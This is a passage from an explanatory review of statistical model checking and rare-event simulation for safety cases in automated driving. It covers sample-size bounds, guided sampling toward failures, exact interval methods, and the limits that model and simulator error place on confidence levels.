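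The algorithm sampled the driver's reaction and searched over the distances, while interval arithmetic handled the choice of lane and the sensor errors. Ellen and colleagues plotted how the interval narrowed over 3,000 iterations at three confidence levels, but did not state a final probability in the text. The algorithm concentrated on certain distances to the car behind but sampled all distances to the vehicle ahead about equally often. They concluded from this that the distance ahead made little difference within the range they considered.

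That conclusion may be premature. With the importance weights, a single draw in this example can count for between 0 and about 4. Even if all 3,000 draws fell into one region, the 95% confidence margin would be about ±9 percentage points before any splitting of the random ranges, and about ±17 with the correction for repeated checks. Individual regions have fewer draws and wider margins. The algorithm would also sample evenly if its estimates did not yet distinguish the regions.

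The order of the quantifiers also limits the result, because the formula puts the choice of lane after the driver's reaction time and braking. This has the same effect as in the coin-toss example. Suppose changing lanes is safer if the driver behind reacts quickly, staying is safer if the reaction is slow, and the two are equally likely. The published order then gives a value of 1, but a car that has to choose first achieves only 0.5.

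A real car has to choose before it can know how fast another driver will react, so the published value is an upper limit on what it could achieve. Ellen and colleagues say they are interested in whether a best choice exists, and their formula expresses that, but it doesn't show that the car would make that choice. Moving the ∃ in front of the two random variables would describe a car that decides in advance, and their algorithm could also evaluate that formula. To assess a particular car, an engineer would have to replace the ∃ with that car's decision rule.

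The group also made an exception that weakens the guarantee. When the possible costs of the two options overlap, interval arithmetic can't determine which is safer, and the algorithm normally splits the region further. Once the ranges of distances and reaction times fall below a certain size, however, the program accepts both options as sufficiently safe. This is reasonable where neither option leads to a collision, because both are then equally harmless. But the rule also counts small regions as successes when both options may end in a serious crash. The reported probability can therefore be too high, which is the dangerous direction for a safety question. Counting an unresolved region as a failure for the lower bound and as a success for the upper bound would have kept the interval valid but made it wider.

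## What can the method contribute to the safety case for automated driving?

A safety case is the argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. For automated cars, it has to address failures that are severe and very rare. In *Verifying Safety of Safety-Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization* (2025), Henning-Günther, Grujic and colleagues assume that fatal failures have a probability of about one in a million or less. The 2014 method can bound such a probability in principle, but its sampling margin shrinks far too slowly as runs are added to confirm a bound that low. Later work in Oldenburg needs far fewer runs, but two of the main studies left out nondeterminism, the choices without probabilities that Fränzle's group had designed the method to handle.

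### How many runs a rare failure requires

Suppose a requirement allows one failure in a billion runs and the analyst wants 95% confidence. Only the upper bound matters, so ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ) in the sample-size formula. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

N ≥ ln(20) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸

runs, even if none of them fails. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes needs far fewer. If the failure probability were 10⁻⁹, the chance of seeing no failure in N runs would be (1 − 10⁻⁹)^N, which falls to 5% at about N = 3 × 10⁹. Three billion failure-free runs are therefore enough, although a single failure among them would raise the number to about 4.7 billion.

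The two numbers differ so much because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the outcomes. It allows for results that vary as much as coin tosses, whereas the results for a rare failure are nearly all zero. The exact calculation doesn't work for the weighted ranges that the 2014 algorithm averages. But Ellen and colleagues mention the empirical Bernstein inequality as a possible substitute for Hoeffding's, and it takes into account how much the samples vary. It would need roughly ten billion runs if none of them failed.

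That is still too many for a realistic driving simulator. In a 2018 study by Fränzle and two colleagues, 10,000 runs took a week. At that speed, three billion runs would take more than 5,700 years, and the three million needed for a bound of one in a million would take almost six years.

Importance sampling and interval arithmetic could together save most of this work. Suppose interval arithmetic proves that a crash can happen only if another driver reacts very slowly and also brakes weakly, a combination with a probability of one in a million. All other cases then contribute exactly zero to the crash probability, and the analyst can take all samples from the dangerous region. For the overall probability to be below 10⁻⁹, a crash within that region must have a probability below one in a thousand. Showing this takes about 3,000 failure-free runs with the exact calculation, or 1.5 million with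 Hoeffding's inequality.

The saving depends on the proof that everything else is safe. If the analyst only believes this, and an undiscovered failure elsewhere has a probability of one in 100,000, the reported bound is 10,000 times too low. The proof requires the model to be written as a formula. The 2014 algorithm also has no rule for steering toward rare failures, since it picks each half of a random variable's range with equal probability.

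### Guiding a simulator towards failures

In their 2018 study, Fränzle and his colleagues used a full driving simulator instead of the formula to test whether a driver assistance system could distract a driver enough to cause an accident. A computer model of a human driver, which researchers had validated against the behaviour of 17 people, drove along 1.1 km of winding road at about 100 km/h while solving small tasks on a display. A bridge pillar stood 2.5 m from the middle of the lane, and the car had to stay more than half a metre away from it. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the car never came closer than about 0.7 m, so the estimated probability of a violation was zero.

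The team then used the distance to the pillar to guide the simulation. The driver model contains thousands of random decisions, such as where the driver looks next. A learning algorithm stored these decisions in a tree and raised the probability of those that had brought the car close to the pillar in earlier runs. Importance weights corrected the estimate for the altered probabilities. In another 10,000 runs, the car came within half a metre of the pillar almost 10% of the time. The closest approach, at about 0.1 m, had an estimated probability of 5 × 10⁻¹³, with a 99% confidence interval from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹¹. The ordinary runs could show only that this probability was below 7 × 10⁻⁴.

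Fränzle and his colleagues argued that a safety verdict depends only on the upper end of the interval, so a sampling strategy should lower that end rather than just narrow the interval. Guided runs showed with 99% confidence that the car would come within a metre of the pillar less than once in 10,000 drives. The ordinary runs did not show this, even though they gave better lower bounds.

These intervals are less reliable than Hoeffding's. The team computed them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. This shows how much the estimate depends on which runs happened to occur, but it can't account for a path to the pillar that no run took. The team also tested the algorithm on a bouncing ball that hits a target with a known probability of 64 in a million. With 1,500 runs per estimate, only about a third of the guided estimates came within 25% of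 the true value. About a fifth did with an established form of importance sampling, and 91% of the estimates from ordinary simulation were zero.

Every choice in the driver model had a probability. Gerwinn, Möhlmann and Sieper (2017) stayed closer to the 2014 method in *Statistical Model Checking for Scenario-based verification of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems). According to Henning-Günther and colleagues, the three researchers treated safety verification as a nested optimization problem and used a randomized search for the maximum to compute confidence bounds.

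Möhlmann also took part in the 2025 study by Henning-Günther and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center in Oldenburg, but Fränzle did not. The researchers simulated a car with adaptive cruise control, which tries to stay 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. That vehicle suddenly brakes from a speed between 24 and 32 m/s to one between 15 and 20 m/s, with all combinations equally likely. They called a run critical if the gap fell more than 12.75 m below its target. At 20 m/s the target is 30 m, so a run can be critical without a crash, with about 17 m still between the cars.

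Each batch had 1,000 simulations. The first 150 were used to search for the most critical speeds. The search algorithm, from the same family as HOO, split the speed range most finely where the shortfall was largest. The other 850 were used to estimate the probability by importance sampling, which favoured these small regions. The regions were fixed by then, so the 850 draws were independent.

All 40 guided batches contained critical runs, while most batches of 1,000 plain random simulations contained none. One guided batch gave a 95% interval from 2.97 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.81 × 10⁻⁵. A plain batch without a critical run gives an upper bound of 0.00368, which is almost 40 times as high. By the usual approximation, plain simulation would need about 210,000 runs to give an interval as narrow as that guided batch did.

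The results were less consistent when the researchers also varied the gap at which the car started to brake and how hard it could brake, and raised the threshold for a critical run. In 20 batches, the median variance was still much lower than with plain simulation, but one outlier made the average higher. The researchers attribute this to a well-known skew in importance sampling, where a few samples can carry very large weights. Such an outlier at least produces a wide interval, but a batch that misses the heavily weighted cases is more dangerous because its interval can be both narrow and too low.

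The study used a textbook approximation for its confidence intervals, so the 95% confidence level is not guaranteed for a batch of this size. The researchers had also run the method 1,000 times on a mathematical function with a known answer. They reported the variance and the average error, which was lower than for plain simulation, but neither shows how often the interval contained the true value.

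The method also assumes that the same speeds always lead to the same result. The researchers therefore gave the cruise control exact positions from the simulator, because a simulated radar would have added noise and made the runs unrepeatable. They leave noisy results, which may require nested simulations, to future work. The 2014 method already handles random outcomes, though not in a simulator.

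### Exact answers for smaller models

Shmarov and Zuliani (2014), in *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters*, object that the sampling-based extension of SiSAT can give only statistical guarantees. Their tool, ProbReach, computes an interval that is certain to contain the failure probability. It divides the ranges of the random parameters into boxes and uses a solver to check each one. A box adds nothing to the failure probability if no value in it can make the system unsafe, and adds its whole probability if no value in it can keep the system safe. ProbReach splits the remaining boxes further.

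This approach is attractive for rare failures because the amount of computation depends on the number of variables and the shape of the dangerous region, not directly on how improbable the region is. However, the parameters in these models are fixed at the start, and only one transition may be possible at any time, which excludes the cooling device.

Fränzle has also worked on exact methods for continuous variables. Gao, working with him, developed one that also divides the variables' ranges into boxes. In an example with three variables, a rough division gave a probability between 0.495 and 0.75, and 482 boxes narrowed this to between 0.7181 and 0.7191, which contains the directly calculated value of 0.71875. By Hoeffding's inequality, sampling would need about 7.4 million draws to give an equally narrow interval at 95% confidence. But the number of boxes, like the number of leaves in SiSAT's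 tree, can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The implementation was a prototype that could handle only one thermostat problem.

D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026), in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction*, present a newer tool for systems with random timers, such as machines that break down and are repaired. The tool avoids the continuous physics that makes hybrid systems hard to analyse. It divides each timer's possible values into intervals with known probabilities. Within an interval, it treats the exact value as a choice without probabilities, so the bounds are safe but pessimistic.

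For a small model with a true minimum of 0.25 and a true maximum of 0.75, the tool computed 0.245 and 0.755 in 1.5 seconds. For a queue with room for 100 jobs, it needed about 95 seconds and more than two million states to show that a probability lay between 0 and 0.979. That interval is certain to contain the probability, but it is so wide that it is hardly more useful than a statistical interval from too few samples.

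Supporters of sampling reply that realistic driving systems are too large for exact methods. Henning-Günther and colleagues add that a simulator is a closed box, which a solver cannot examine. This is a good argument for simulation, but it also counts against the 2014 method, because a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images has no compact formula that either exact methods or the 2014 method could use.

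In a safety case, the 2014 method is therefore better suited to small, explicit parts of the system, such as a rule for changing lanes combined with simple equations of motion. Exact methods are an alternative for such parts, but sampling has an advantage when there are many random variables, and the nested trees are useful when choices without probabilities occur at several steps.

### What the confidence level does not cover

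A confidence level allows for unlucky sampling, but not for a wrong model or a wrong input distribution. In an invented example, a collision happens whenever a driver takes more than two seconds to react, and reaction times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. If the mean is 1.0 seconds, the probability of a collision is about 0.04%. If it is 1.4 seconds, the probability is about 2.3%, more than fifty times as high. An analyst who wrongly assumes the lower mean can run a billion simulations and get a very narrow interval around the wrong value.

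Probability estimates for rare events are particularly sensitive to this kind of error. The critical speeds in the 2025 braking study make up only about 0.006% of all combinations, the same area as a square with sides of 0.05 m/s. If real traffic produced these speeds twice as often as the uniform distribution does, the probability of a critical event would double. The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹³ from the bridge study is even less reliable, because it depends on how a driver model behaves in extremely unusual situations, which data from 17 people can't confirm.

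The 2014 method can cover some of this uncertainty. The analyst can put an ∃ in front of the mean reaction time and let it range from 1.0 to 1.4 seconds. The result is then 2.3%, the worst case in that range. But the analyst still has to choose the range and the type of distribution, and the result does not cover anything the model leaves out.

A safety case also has to relate the result for one scenario to driving as a whole. In *Exploiting Learning and Scenario-based Specification Languages for the Verification and Validation*, Damm and Galbas propose using statistical model checking to build a catalogue of test scenarios. The catalogue is meant to provide a formal confidence level that vehicles tested with it will also control critical situations in real traffic. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point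 out that the overall risk is the sum of the failure probabilities of all scenarios, each weighted by how often the scenario occurs. If a car encountered the braking scenario once every 10,000 km, the upper bound of 9.81 × 10⁻⁵ would mean at most one critical event in about 100 million km, compared with one in about 10 million km if it encountered the scenario every 1,000 km.

The simulator may be wrong as well. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a real-world estimate into three parts: the sampling error in the simulation, the sampling error on the road and the simulator's own bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first. In their illustration, 17 of 500 road tests end in a near miss, a rate of 3.4%. After the engineers improve the simulator, 50,000 simulated tests give an interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. But the road tests are compatible with any rate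 from about 1.8% to 5.0%, so the real-world rate is known much less precisely than the simulated interval suggests.

Comparing a simulator with a few hundred road tests hardly checks whether it predicts rare failures correctly. If one test in a million ends in a crash, 500 road tests will almost certainly contain none, so a simulator in which cars never crash will seem to match them perfectly.

Perception is harder still to model. In the expressway example, the sensors could misjudge distances and speeds only by a bounded amount. The guarantee does not cover a different kind of error, such as a camera system missing a vehicle completely, unless the analyst has included it in the formula. In *What constitutes a viable statistical guarantee?*, an undated abstract for a talk, Fränzle writes that it is only partly understood what causes failures in object detection and in judging other people's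 intentions, and how such errors spread through a system. He concludes that rigorous models of these failures seem out of reach for now.

Fränzle asks whether the seemingly obvious alternative, extensive testing on the road or in simulation, is as simple as it looks. He says that his talk addresses the main difficulties, but the abstract does not list them. Zhao and colleagues describe some difficulties that apply to vehicle testing in general. The usual formulas assume independent tests and a constant failure probability, but manufacturers update their software and roads change. If each group of ten tests came from the same drive and always had the same outcome, three million failure-free tests would count as only 300,000, and the upper bound on the failure probability would be ten times higher.

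Zhao and colleagues also note that testing alone cannot demonstrate extremely high reliability. They suggest Bayesian methods, which combine test results with earlier evidence about a system. One version needs only partial prior knowledge and assumes the least favourable case consistent with it. A bound on the failure probability of a lane-change rule could be part of that earlier evidence if engineers can also justify the model used to derive it. Researchers do not yet know how to turn such evidence into a justified starting assumption about the whole vehicle.
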